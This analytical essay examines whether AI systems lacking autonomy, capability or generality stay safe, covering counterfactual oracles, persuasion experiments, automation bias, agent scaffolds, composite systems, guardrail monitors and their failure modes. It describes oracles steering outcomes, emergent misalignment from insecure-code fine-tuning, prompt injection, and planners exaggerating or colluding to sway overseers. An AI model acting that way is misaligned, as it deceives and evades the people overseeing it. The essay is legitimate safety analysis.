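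Rewarding accuracy after the event makes this worse. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where failure counts as 1 and survival as 0. If the system announces the true probability of failure, *p*, the expected error is *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.09 for the calm forecast but only 0.0099 for the alarming one, so training would favour the forecast that ruins the bank. This could happen even if the system had no hostility towards banks and could act only through its answers.

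*Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) describes a remedy, the counterfactual oracle, which forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Occasionally, at random, a machine erases the answer before anyone sees it, and only these occasions count towards the system's score. An answer that nobody reads can't influence anyone, so training no longer favours answers that steer people. In the bank example, the oracle would forecast 10%.

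Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal includes a similar safeguard. Users could ask Scientist AI about an imagined world in which its output has no influence, and a second copy could assess whether publishing the answer would cause harm.

A counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, which is slightly different from the real world. The difference hardly matters for tomorrow's weather, but it matters for the bank, because its customers do read the forecast. It also means the oracle can't directly forecast what will happen if people follow its advice.

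In the 2026 version of Scientist AI, the system would instead estimate what would follow from each possible announcement. If several announcements would make themselves true, separate software would choose among them using rules that people can inspect. People could then see how the choice about the bank was made, but whoever wrote the rules would still have considerable influence over the bank's future.

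### Persuasion

Persuasion is a more direct way of steering people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured it across four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. As a baseline, other participants chatted with an AI about something non-political.

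The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. One group came from the top tenth of a tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was made up of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. These debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned after eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

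| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans, in points | Lead of the AI over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| The same coached debaters, with the AI limited to human speed and length | 9.7 | 0.0 |

None of the 275 humans in these two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the human groups. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for the charity Save the Children.

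The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. In the first experiment, the debaters wrote about 54 words per message in about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. With limits on its speed and message length, the AI only matched the coached debaters.

An AI model had no such advantage in formal debates. According to *This House Debates AI* (2026), it won 51.2% of its debates against human experts and came sixth out of 21 debaters. Raters generally found it clearer and more confident than the humans, but no more convincing. The models and tasks differed, so the comparison is rough. Part of the difference could be that debate raters see both sides of an argument, while a participant in a private conversation with a persuader may see only one.

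Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their AI to persuade, so their results show its ability to persuade rather than how it would act as an ordinary adviser. But they told it to persuade by supplying information, which a good adviser also does, and a reader may find it hard to tell whether an adviser chose facts to inform or to persuade. The participants were members of the public, and specialists making decisions in their own field might be harder to sway. Knowing more about an issue did reduce the AI's lead over human persuaders, but only from 7.0 to 5.4 points.

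An adviser with no goals of its own can still steer people towards its owner's goals, and it doesn't need to be especially capable to do so. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) summarises earlier experiments with nearly 77,000 people, which showed that extra training can make small models as persuasive as very large ones. Aguirre expects AI helpers from technology companies to replace search engines as a way of persuading customers and making money from them. He proposes assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests first.

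An organisation could protect its decisions by limiting how much an AI adviser writes and by having someone argue the opposite case. Neither measure protects them fully, since even the AI with limited output was as persuasive as coached champions.

### Do people keep deciding?

Aguirre warns of an executive who ends up clicking "yes, go ahead" on an AI aide's advice. The executive does this because they have found that checking the advice rarely changes anything, not because the aide has deceived anyone.

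Experts can rely too much on advice even when they could judge the matter themselves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The radiologists may have taken less care than usual because no patient's treatment depended on their answers, but the difference is very large.

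In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found a similar problem in a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they sometimes followed its recommendations when these contradicted both their training and instruments that were always right. Participants without the aid did better on the monitoring part of the task.

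The number of decisions also matters. Suppose a passive system makes 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day, and one person has to approve or reject each one. Without breaks, the reviewer has 2.4 minutes for each. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, the reviewer can properly check only 16 recommendations a day, or 8%.

Suppose also that 1% of the recommendations are seriously wrong, which makes two a day. If the reviewer checks 16 at random and approves the others unread, they will catch a wrong one about every six days, while about 11 others take effect. Checking everything would take 100 hours a day, or between 12 and 13 reviewers. A reviewer who approves everything unread is right 99% of the time, so colleagues could take a while to notice.

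Checking the most important recommendations works better than checking at random. If ten a day are hard to reverse, the reviewer can spend half an hour on each and have three hours left for the other 190, or just under a minute each. This guards against the worst errors if someone can reliably identify which recommendations are hard to reverse. An employer could also ask reviewers to record their own opinion before they see the system's, and occasionally insert a deliberately wrong recommendation.

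All of this takes time, and people often prefer speed. Yudkowsky observed in his reply to Karnofsky that most software already acts without asking anyone. A car's stability control, for example, makes corrections without waiting for the driver's approval, because the delay would outweigh the benefit of asking.

Aguirre's safe harbour does little to prevent this. Whether a system counts as passive depends on what it can do without people, not on how carefully people use it. A developer could therefore keep the lighter liability even if its customers approved every recommendation without reading it. To protect the human role, the law would also need to regulate customers, for instance by limiting how many important recommendations one person may approve in a day.

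### Ashby's law and the power to refuse

In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre argues that people could not control a superintelligence, partly on the basis of the law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. Roughly, the law is that a controller needs as much variety in its responses as there is in the disturbances it has to counteract. In a simple version, if there are *D* possible disturbances and the controller has *R* possible responses, the number of different outcomes is at least *D*/*R*. A controller with ten possible responses to 1,000 possible disturbances can't reduce the number of outcomes below 100.

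The law doesn't prevent a person from blocking a superhuman adviser's proposals, even though the adviser can produce far more proposals than the person has ways of responding. This version of the law applies only when the same response to different disturbances leads to different outcomes, and refusing a proposal doesn't meet that condition. If a manager rejects a plan, the company carries on as before, whatever the plan was. The manager can therefore block any number of plans with a single response, without matching the complexity of the system that produced them.

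People can block a superhuman system's plans without having to predict or redirect everything it does internally, so controlling decisions is in this respect easier than controlling the system. An agent could respond to a refusal by trying something else, which would make the refusal less effective, but a passive system can only offer another answer.

However, a manager who refused everything would get no benefit from the system. To benefit, the manager has to tell good proposals from bad ones. This doesn't require much information in Ashby's sense. If 1% of proposals are bad, the minimum is on average

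−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits per proposal,

which is less than the answer to a single yes-or-no question. But the figure takes no account of how hard the information is to obtain. A computer may be able to check a Lean proof in minutes, while nobody may know how to find out in advance whether a plan to reform an economy will work.

Refusing also has to lead to an acceptable result. If a company's rivals all follow good advice from their systems, a company that carries on as before may go bankrupt. A general whose system warns of incoming missiles may have a few minutes to respond. Ignoring the warning is disastrous if it is true, so the general can't avoid judging whether it is.

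## Whether the missing property stays missing

People can refuse a passive system's advice only while the system remains passive. The cases for weak and narrow agents make similar assumptions, but a weak agent may improve and a narrow one may become broader. Somebody may also add the missing property on purpose, which is much harder for some systems than for others. A short program can make a capable model autonomous, while making a Go program general would mean building a different system.

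### How a scaffold turns answers into actions

A language model on its own only produces text. To make it an agent, a programmer surrounds it with a scaffold, ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual loop:

1. The software sends the model the user's goal, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far.
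2. The model replies with the next step, in a format that the software can read.
3. The software carries out that step, for example by searching the web or running some code.
4. The software adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model, until it reaches a stopping condition.

Suppose an airline cancels a traveller's flight. The model suggests looking for other flights, the software finds some, the model picks one, and the software buys the ticket. In each round, the model only suggests what to do next. The software has replaced the person who would have decided whether to follow the advice, and it follows the advice every time.

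The loop works because models are trained on text that is full of examples of how people get things done, including instructions, computer code, and records of mistakes and how people fixed them. A model can therefore contain a good deal of information about how to act, even if it has never done so.

Aguirre gives a 90% chance that known techniques will bring AI agency up to human level, and only a 5% chance that it will need new ones. His estimate is high because the method is simple. Language models, he notes, "can be made agents via wrappers." He says general AI systems mostly worked as assistants until early 2025 partly because developers designed them that way, but mainly because they weren't competent enough to be trusted with complex actions. If he is right, their passivity was largely due to their limited competence, and we should expect it to fade as they improve.

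A scaffold also gives people a place to put controls. The model can't use a tool that the software doesn't offer, and the software can log every step or stop the model after a set number of steps. But *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that these controls may weaken. Developers increasingly train models on many-step tasks and reward them for success, so the models themselves learn which tool to use, when to stop and how to recover from errors. A model trained this way relies less on its scaffold, and people have fewer points where they can intervene.

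### The pressure to take people out of the loop

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen gives an economic and a technical reason to expect agents to displace tools. The economic reason is that users want results more than advice. Someone who asks Google Maps for a route wants to arrive, and might prefer not to drive at all. People are also slow. If human work takes up a share *h* of the time a task takes, speeding up everything else can make the task at most 1/*h* times as fast (Amdahl's law).

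Suppose an AI system takes 54 minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes six minutes to review it. Dropping the review would make the process about 11% faster, which may not be worth the risk. If the system becomes 100 times faster, it needs 32 seconds, and the review takes up 92% of the total time. Dropping the review would then make the process 12 times as fast. The temptation to remove the reviewer therefore grows as the system gets faster, even if the review is just as valuable.

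The review may also become less valuable. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. Grandmasters initially chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, but later players mainly picked from its suggestions. From about 2007, according to Branwen, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, including mouse slips.

His technical argument is that the ability to choose improves thinking as well as acting. A system that can decide what to look up, which data to learn from and how long to work on a problem will usually outperform one that can't. He adds that an agent can always imitate a tool by only giving answers, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

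This comparison assumes that the agent learns when to do nothing, and it concerns performance, not safety. Many of Branwen's examples are choices inside the computer, such as which part of an image to examine closely. A system could make these choices and still be passive in Aguirre's sense. The argument is stronger where learning requires experiments. A drug-discovery system that chooses each compound to test based on the previous result will probably learn more per test than one that works through a fixed list, so a laboratory would have a reason to let the system order tests directly.

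In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects less pressure towards general agents. He argues that customers want particular services, such as translation or spacecraft design, and that no single service needs every ability at once. A collection of bounded services, some of which develop new services, could supply everything people might want from a general agent. Developers who optimise a component for one task would also tend to remove whatever the task doesn't need, because it wastes resources.

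Drexler agrees that speed favours direct AI control of "tactical" actions like guiding missiles and trading shares. But strategic decisions usually allow time for thought, and a system that could make excellent decisions could instead offer people excellent options to choose from. Leaders could therefore keep their authority without falling behind their rivals.

This seems right for a board considering a merger, but much work falls between missile guidance and grand strategy. A company may handle thousands of refunds, orders and job applications a day, each too minor for a senior manager and together expensive to review. Branwen's argument is stronger for such work. The behaviour of AI companies also supports him. Aguirre reported in March 2025 that they were shifting their focus to autonomous, expert-level general agents. But Drexler was arguing mainly against the need for agents that modify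 themselves and pursue open-ended goals, and he counted bounded agents among his services, so this shift doesn't clearly refute him.

Drexler also concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that somebody will probably build general agents "unless actively prevented". His argument is a reason to think that society could give up such agents without losing much, but not that the market will do so unprompted.

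### What a system does and what it could do

A developer could still decide to keep a capable system passive. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, treat autonomy as a choice people make when they put a system to use. They distinguish six levels: no AI, then AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and fully autonomous agent. More capable models "unlock" the higher levels, but people still choose which one to use. Developers might build AGI without letting it act autonomously, or allow it more autonomy in some settings than in others.

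Morris and colleagues judge a system's capability by its potential, whether or not anyone deploys it, but they judge its autonomy by how people use it. Judging autonomy by use helps regulate how people use AI, because the same model may be fairly safe as a consultant to doctors and dangerous in charge of a hospital's power supply. But even if one person uses a model only as a consultant, the next person can give it more autonomy.

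Aguirre applies the test of potential to autonomy too. His tiers include systems that "can easily be made to perform" many-step tasks, wording the Future of Life Institute omits, and his safe harbour for passive systems has a similar condition about "modest modification". Neither text works through the cases below, so the entries are an interpretation.

| System | Institute's tier test | Aguirre's tier test | Aguirre's safe harbour for passive systems |
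|---|---|---|---|
| Capable general model that only answers questions | Probably not autonomous | Probably autonomous, if a simple scaffold is enough | Probably unavailable |
| The same model inside a scaffold | Autonomous | Autonomous | Unavailable |
| General model that fails at long tasks even inside a scaffold | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Available |

The last row may explain why Aguirre lists GPT-4 as lacking strong autonomy, even though he knows that scaffolds can turn language models into agents. A scaffold would let GPT-4 attempt long tasks, but the model would fail too often to count as performing them.

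The institute counts OpenAI's o3 as strong in only two properties, but Aguirre suggests that "a tooled and scaffolded" o3 might already work at expert level in mathematics, programming and some sciences, with "significant but limited autonomy". If that scaffold is easy to build, o3 itself could belong in the tier for all three properties under his wording. Few capable general models would then count as passive, unless their developers had made them hard to scaffold.

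The institute's wording has the opposite problem, because a developer could sell a model that only answers questions, leave customers to add the loop, and still call the product passive. Aguirre's wording prevents this, but it also treats a question-answering system in a hospital as if it were already running the wards. Much depends on what "easily" and "modest" mean. A regulator could make them measurable by giving a few competent engineers two weeks and the tools that any customer could buy, then seeing how much they could get the model to do on its own.

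### How a weak agent stops being weak

Small improvements in reliability can turn a poor agent into a good one. If an agent completes each step of a task correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it completes all *n* steps correctly with probability *p*ⁿ. It therefore has an even chance of completing a task that is ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps long.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Length of task with an even chance of success |
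|---|---|---|
| 97% | 54% | 23 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 steps |

Raising an agent's success rate on single steps from 97% to 99% triples the length of the tasks it can finish half the time. Suppose human experts get 99% of steps right. An agent at 97% would complete 20-step tasks much less often than they do and would seem safely weak. At 99.5%, it would complete 90% of them and beat the experts. A regulator who tested only single steps would see modest progress and have little warning that the agent was about to overtake the experts.

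The agent can improve in this way even if nobody changes the model. Suppose it gets 97% of steps right, and a new scaffold checks each step, catches two-thirds of the errors and lets the model try again once. If the second attempt is also 97% reliable and the check never rejects correct work, the reliability of each step becomes

0.97 + 0.03 × ⅔ × 0.97 ≈ 98.9%,

and the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 54% to 81%.

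Real errors are rarely independent, and some come more from inability than from carelessness. If an agent can't do one of the 20 steps at all, making it more reliable at the other 19 won't let it finish the task. The calculation is most relevant to agents that can do every step but often make mistakes.

Longer reasoning can also raise performance. Aguirre reports how OpenAI models from 2024 and early 2025 scored on a set of PhD-level science questions on which human experts averaged 70%. GPT-4o scored 56%, while the closely related o1 and o3, which do much more computation before they answer, scored 78% and 88%. o1 and o3 also had further training, so the figures don't isolate the effect of longer reasoning. Answering exam questions is also different from completing a long task.

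Evidence on scaffolds is less precise. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* says that poor tools or a badly designed interface may make a model look less capable than it is, and that fixes that seem minor can then produce large gains. This is a general observation, and the paper does not measure the gains. Similarly, Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as expert in principle but perhaps only competent in practice, because most users struggled to write good instructions for it.

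A developer who wants the safe harbour for weak systems could therefore test with a mediocre scaffold and honestly report a low score. Applying the condition about modification to weak systems as well as passive ones would help, but testers cannot try scaffolds that do not exist yet.

### Narrow products on general models

Some narrow systems have never learned anything outside their domain. A Go program trained only on Go has no hidden ability to write emails, so making it general would require new data, a lot of new training and probably a different design. This kind of narrowness is harder to reverse than any other lack of generality, autonomy or superhuman capability.

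Other products are general models that companies restrict to a narrow use, so removing the restriction makes them general again. An airline might build a booking assistant on a general language model and instruct it to discuss only flights. The model keeps its abilities in chemistry, programming and persuasion, and a customer who gets around the instructions may be able to use them.

A system's training objective doesn't determine whether it is narrow or general. Aguirre thinks it is misleading to call language models narrow on the grounds that they only learn to predict words, because predicting text well requires many different abilities. His safe harbour requires makers to have "specifically designed and trained" a narrow system for its tasks, which should exclude the airline's assistant if only its instructions limit it.

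It's less clear what should happen if the airline also fine-tunes the model by training it further on bookings. Aguirre expects developers to spend perhaps half of their permitted computation on general training and the other half on a narrower range of tasks. He writes that the result would be superhuman narrow skill "backstopped by near-human general intelligence". Such a system might be a better product than a purely narrow one, but it would be narrow mainly in the tasks it excels at. If it also acted autonomously, its developer could hardly rely on ignorance of the outside world to keep it confined.

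Fine-tuning on one task can also change how a general model behaves on other tasks. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) builds on an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several language models on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws. The models produced insecure code, and they also behaved in toxic and harmful ways when given general prompts unrelated to coding. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

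Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't develop the broad misbehaviour, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. The second result suggests that flawed code alone doesn't cause the problem. The models that misbehaved may have learned something more general from examples of an assistant giving people bad code without a good reason.

The experiment undermines the idea that narrow training has only narrow consequences. A company that fine-tuned a model for one job and tested it only on that job could miss a serious change in how it behaved when users asked about something else. But the experiment doesn't show that specialising a model is usually harmful, since training on secure code had no such effect. Nor did the fine-tuning make the models more general, since they were general to begin with.

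Drexler is more optimistic about products that contain broad knowledge. He argues that a translation system can benefit from knowing a lot about the world and still only translate. Developers can limit such a system from outside by controlling what information it receives, how large it is and what they train it to do. His argument is strongest when the system can only return a translation. It is weaker for an agent with access to a computer, because the agent can use broad knowledge in many ways.

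### Rules that could hold a property in place

The missing properties differ in who could restore them and what an inspector would need to look for.

| Missing property | Who could most easily restore it | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Any customer who can connect the model to other software | Which tools and permissions the model has, and how much it does without approval |
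| Capability | The developer, through an update, or a customer with a better scaffold | Performance on long tasks with the best available scaffold |
| Generality, in a general model sold for one use | A customer who gets around the restrictions | Behaviour outside the advertised use |
| Generality, in a system trained for one domain | A developer with new data and computing power | Records of what the system learned from |

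Caps on computing power do little to keep a model passive, because a scaffold needs hardly any computation of its own, but they are better suited to limiting capability. Aguirre's accounting rules close one obvious loophole, using a very large model to train a small one, by counting the computation that went into the large model toward the small model's total.

Better algorithms are a bigger problem for the caps. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition which found that the computation needed to reach a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If advanced AI improved at the same rate, the computation needed for a given capability would fall about a hundredfold in five years (2.5⁵ ≈ 98). A model as capable as one at his training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would then need only about 10²⁵. After about two and a half years, such a model could already qualify for the "small" safe harbour,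 whose threshold he sets at no more than a tenth of the cap. He accepts that regulators might have to lower the caps, and that computation might eventually become a poor guide to capability.

The cap on operation limits a system's speed more than its skill. Aguirre proposes a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, and he estimates that o3 would have needed roughly that rate to solve the puzzles in ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, as fast as a competent person. A system running at a tenth of that rate could solve the same puzzles but would take ten times as long. Slowing down a weak agent could still be useful.

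Licences can do more about autonomy, provided the model stays on the developer's computers. A licence could forbid the developer from offering certain tools, or require it to stop a model after a set number of steps. Customers could still run the loop on their own machines and send each step as an ordinary question. The developer might detect this from a rapid series of requests that each continue the last, so a licence could also require it to look for that pattern. None of these measures work once the model's weights are public, and Aguirre expects even closed models to spread unless there is very strong assurance that they will stay secure.

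He also suggests two ways of making models harder to turn into agents. Developers could train "myopic" models with little ability to plan, or oracles that avoid questions about what to do. But a scaffold can supply much of the planning that a myopic model lacks. Aguirre himself notes in a table that scaffolding can strongly aid planning, and he gives an 85% chance that known techniques will bring planning to human level. A user could get around an oracle's restriction by rephrasing a request for action as a question, such as what a competent travel agent would do next. Both methods might still make the conversion difficult enough that nobody could "easily" do it, which is all his definition requires.

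A safety case can cover any of the properties, but it describes a system at one moment. To remain useful, it would have to state which changes it allows and lapse after any other change, such as added tools, a longer memory or fine-tuning. This would be difficult if the system changed often. In early 2025, Aguirre already saw preliminary experiments in which AI systems created their own scaffolds and tools, which he expected to take days or weeks. An authority that needed months for each approval would have to assess a range of possible scaffolds in advance.

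An inspector could rely less on prediction when checking whether a system is narrow. Aguirre describes "attested training", in which computer chips produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and computation that went into a model. An inspector could use this proof to confirm that a chess program had learned only from chess, or to find that the model behind an airline's booking assistant had learned from a large part of the internet.

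## What happens when permitted systems are combined

A chemical company that wants to develop a cheaper fertiliser buys four AI systems that each lack one of the three properties. A passive superhuman planner writes instructions but takes no action. A weak general agent sends emails, fills in forms and operates other software, all somewhat worse than a human expert would. One narrow superhuman tool makes and tests compounds in an automated laboratory, and another buys raw materials.

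The company's programmers then connect the four systems. The agent follows the planner's instructions without waiting for approval, passes the specialised steps to the tools and reports the results to the planner, which writes the next instructions.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Low | High | High |
| Agent | High | High | Low |
| Laboratory tool | High | Low | High |
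| Purchasing tool | High | Low | High |
| All four, connected | High, from the agent and the automatic connections | High, from the planner and the agent | High, from the planner and the tools |

The composite system has all three properties, although none of its components does. But the last row assumes that the components work well together, which isn't guaranteed.

### What each component gains from the others

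Suppose the fertiliser plan has 20 steps. The agent gets each of 14 steps right 99% of the time, but the other six need expert skill, and it gets each of them right only 60% of the time. If its errors are independent, its chance of completing the plan is 0.99¹⁴ × 0.6⁶, or about 4%. If the tools take over the six hard steps and get each right 99% of the time, the chance rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, even though the agent hasn't improved. If one in 20 handovers to the tools failed, the chance would be about 60%.

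Better plans help too, according to *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark for systems in which one language model plans and another carries out the plan. When Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did both jobs, the system scored about 30%. When the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and 2.0 Flash carried out the plans, it scored about 50%. A weak planner generally hurt performance more than a weak executor did, and a stronger executor could not make up for a weak planner.

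*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) gives a reason to expect smaller gains from combining systems. Agents given an explicit plan but run in an ordinary loop did only modestly better than agents without one. The gains were much larger when the surrounding software suited the type of plan. A regulator would therefore have to test the combined system, because testing its components separately would not show how capable it is.

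The argument from superior force depends on a weak agent losing a drawn-out contest with people, but in the composite the agent can ask the planner for help. If an accountant freezes its payments, the agent can ask how to get them released and send her the planner's reply word for word. The planner has only answered a question, as it would for anyone. People can still make the agent weak again by disconnecting the planner, except that the agent keeps any plans it has already received.

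The tools still work only within their domains and have no information about the outside world, but this no longer protects anyone, because the planner and the agent have that information and control how the tools are used. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety in AI, gives the example of making a drug, where each step may be harmless but the whole sequence illegal. A laboratory tool that handles one step at a time might be unable to detect the sequence.

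The planner's passivity protected people because somebody could refuse its advice, but the company has replaced that person with software that always follows the advice. Aguirre might say that the planner was never passive because it is so easy to connect to an agent, but by that standard few capable general models would be passive.

### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves with a deliberately small example that safe components can form an unsafe system. Suppose a forbidden result *f* requires two capabilities, *u*₁ and *u*₂, at the same time. Let cl(*A*) be everything that a system can eventually do if it starts with the capabilities in *A*. Then

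cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁} and cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}, but cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}.

At the chemical company, *u*₁ could be the laboratory tool's access to secret formulas, and *u*₂ the agent's ability to email outsiders. Neither system alone can leak the formulas, but together they can.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematical observation isn't new and that security specialists have studied such combinations for decades. In 900 records of AI systems using several tools, taken from public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a step that needed several earlier results together. This shows that such dependencies are common, not that 42.6% of the tasks were dangerous. (Spera works for an AI company, and a provisional patent covers the method.)

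The same mathematics also lets a computer quickly work out everything the combined system could do, given a complete list of capabilities and the rules by which they combine. But writing that list is difficult if the agent can write and run its own programs.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an agent that runs a harmless program and then, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. To predict whether the agent will cause harm, an inspector has to predict whether the first program will finish, and no method can do that for every program. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, prediction is possible in principle but may take impractically long.

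These results rule out a test that works for every agent, but engineers may still be able to build a particular composite that they can prove safe. The results also depend on the agent being able to run arbitrary programs, so an agent that can only choose from a short list of fixed actions should be easier to check.

Long before AI agents existed, software engineers found that features that work correctly by themselves can cause trouble together. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) relates this problem to "feature interaction". A newer example is prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. If a company's AI system only summarises web pages, a malicious page can do little harm, but it can do much more if the system can also make payments.

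### The case for controllable composites

Aguirre nevertheless expects combined systems to be part of the solution. He wants AI components and ordinary software to work together in ways that people can monitor and understand. Some components might be black boxes, but none would be close to AGI, and only the combined system would be "both highly general and highly capable".

His composite is under strict human control and he doesn't call it "highly autonomous", so it has only two of the three properties and doesn't contradict his rule. In a footnote, he accepts that AI systems could communicate more efficiently in ways that people can't follow, but thinks human understanding should take priority.

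Another footnote cites Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, the proposal to supply broad capability through many bounded services. Drexler describes how such services could design an engineering product. One would turn a customer's wishes into an informal description, and another would turn that into a technical specification. Others would propose designs, simulate them and score them. The resulting design would then be screened and compared with competing designs before anyone used the product.

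The chemical company could arrange its systems this way. A manager would approve the fertiliser specification, choose among several formulas and authorise the purchases, and no AI system would pass instructions directly to the next.

People could then inspect the text passed between the stages without understanding how the components work. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that this text can be less informative than it looks, because a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. The manager should therefore pay more attention to commands than to explanations, since an order for 40 tonnes of potash has the same effect whatever reason the planner gives for it.

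Giving each component its own bounded task would also reduce its incentive to influence the manager. Suppose a plan is worth $1 million to the company, and the manager has a 50% chance of accepting it if the planner describes it honestly and a 90% chance if the planner exaggerates. If developers reward the planner for results, exaggerating raises its expected reward from $500,000 to $900,000. Drexler suggests rewarding advice for how good the result would be if the recipient accepted it, so that both descriptions would earn the same reward. But he warns that competition may still favour advisers that tell customers what they like to hear.

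The company could also have some systems propose plans and others criticise them. If three critics each missed a dangerous plan 30% of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. Drexler thinks such systems are unlikely to work together to deceive people if they are numerous, have different knowledge and roles, and keep no memory from one problem to the next. Deception would be especially hard to sustain if a single critic could expose it. He therefore sees no reason to expect a set of services to naturally become one agent with its own goals.

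*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that when language models consider a question one after another, an early judgement can spread through the group whether or not it is correct, and changing the order can change the result. To stay independent, the company's critics should therefore see the plan but not one another's verdicts.

Drexler's design is a good answer to the problem of the fertiliser composite, but only because it changes how the company connects the components, which could be identical in both versions. His version is safe only if the manager can judge the proposals at each stage and has time to do so. Drexler also warns that connected services might develop risky, agent-like behaviour that nobody intended.

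The company could turn the careful version into the automatic one with a small software change. Aguirre hopes that caps on computation will make modular systems more practical than giant networks. That would encourage companies to build composites, but it wouldn't give them a reason to keep the managers.

### Monitors without goals

A composite may take too many actions for managers to approve each one, so a company could have another AI system check the actions. Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI, their predictor without goals, as a guardrail. *AI Safety* gives the example of an agent trying to install a software patch. The predictor would estimate the likely benefits and harms, along with their uncertainty, and ordinary software would then compare these estimates with fixed thresholds before allowing the installation.

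In the version by Bengio and colleagues, the designers specify a harmful event *H*, such as a chemical leak. The guardrail steps in if the predicted log-odds of *H* rise too far compared with doing nothing:

log-odds(*H* if the system acts) − log-odds(*H* if it does not) ≥ *α*.

The log-odds of an event with probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and the designers choose *α*. If they set *α* to ln 2, the guardrail blocks any action that would at least double the odds of a leak. It would block an order that raised the probability of a leak from 0.1% to 1%, which multiplies the odds by about ten. It would allow an order that raised it from 20% to 30%, which adds much more risk but multiplies the odds by only 1.7.

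Small increases in risk can also accumulate. Suppose the odds of a leak start at one in a million, and the guardrail compares the odds after each action only with the odds just before it. It would allow 20 actions in a row that each multiplied the odds by 1.9, which would raise the probability of a leak to about 27%. The designers would therefore need to limit the total risk as well as the risk from each action.

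The guardrail works only if the designers specified the right harms, the predictor is accurate and has no hidden aims, and the agent can't bypass the guardrail. Blocking an action also has to be safe. If the laboratory tool is halfway through a chemical reaction, doing nothing could be the most dangerous choice, so Bengio and colleagues say that such uses need a cautious default action.

Monitors can also miss things that an agent fails to do. According to *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026), existing monitors mostly check whether an agent is doing something forbidden. Such a monitor might not react if the agent learned of a leak and didn't warn the staff.

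The theorems in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) imply that a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to an agent more powerful than itself. But if a trusted monitor has to be as intelligent as the untrusted agent it checks, the company could use the monitor for the work instead.

One reply is that the company needs a system that acts, and making the monitor act would remove much of the reason to trust it. This is a good reason to keep the weak agent but not an untrusted planner, because a trusted predictor as capable as the planner could presumably compare possible plans itself. A less capable monitor could still catch many harmful actions, but the company would also need spending limits and human approval for the most dangerous steps.

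### Models, products or deployments

Aguirre's tiers classify AI "systems", and he doesn't say whether several connected products count as one. If they don't, the planner's developer could claim the safe harbour for passive systems, the agent's developer could claim it for weak systems, and the tools' developers could claim it for narrow systems. The chemical company might still be strictly liable for operating the combination, but might be unable to pay for the damage from a disaster.

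His count of computation has a clearer boundary. It covers everything that could have affected an output, but stops wherever a person has significantly changed the input.

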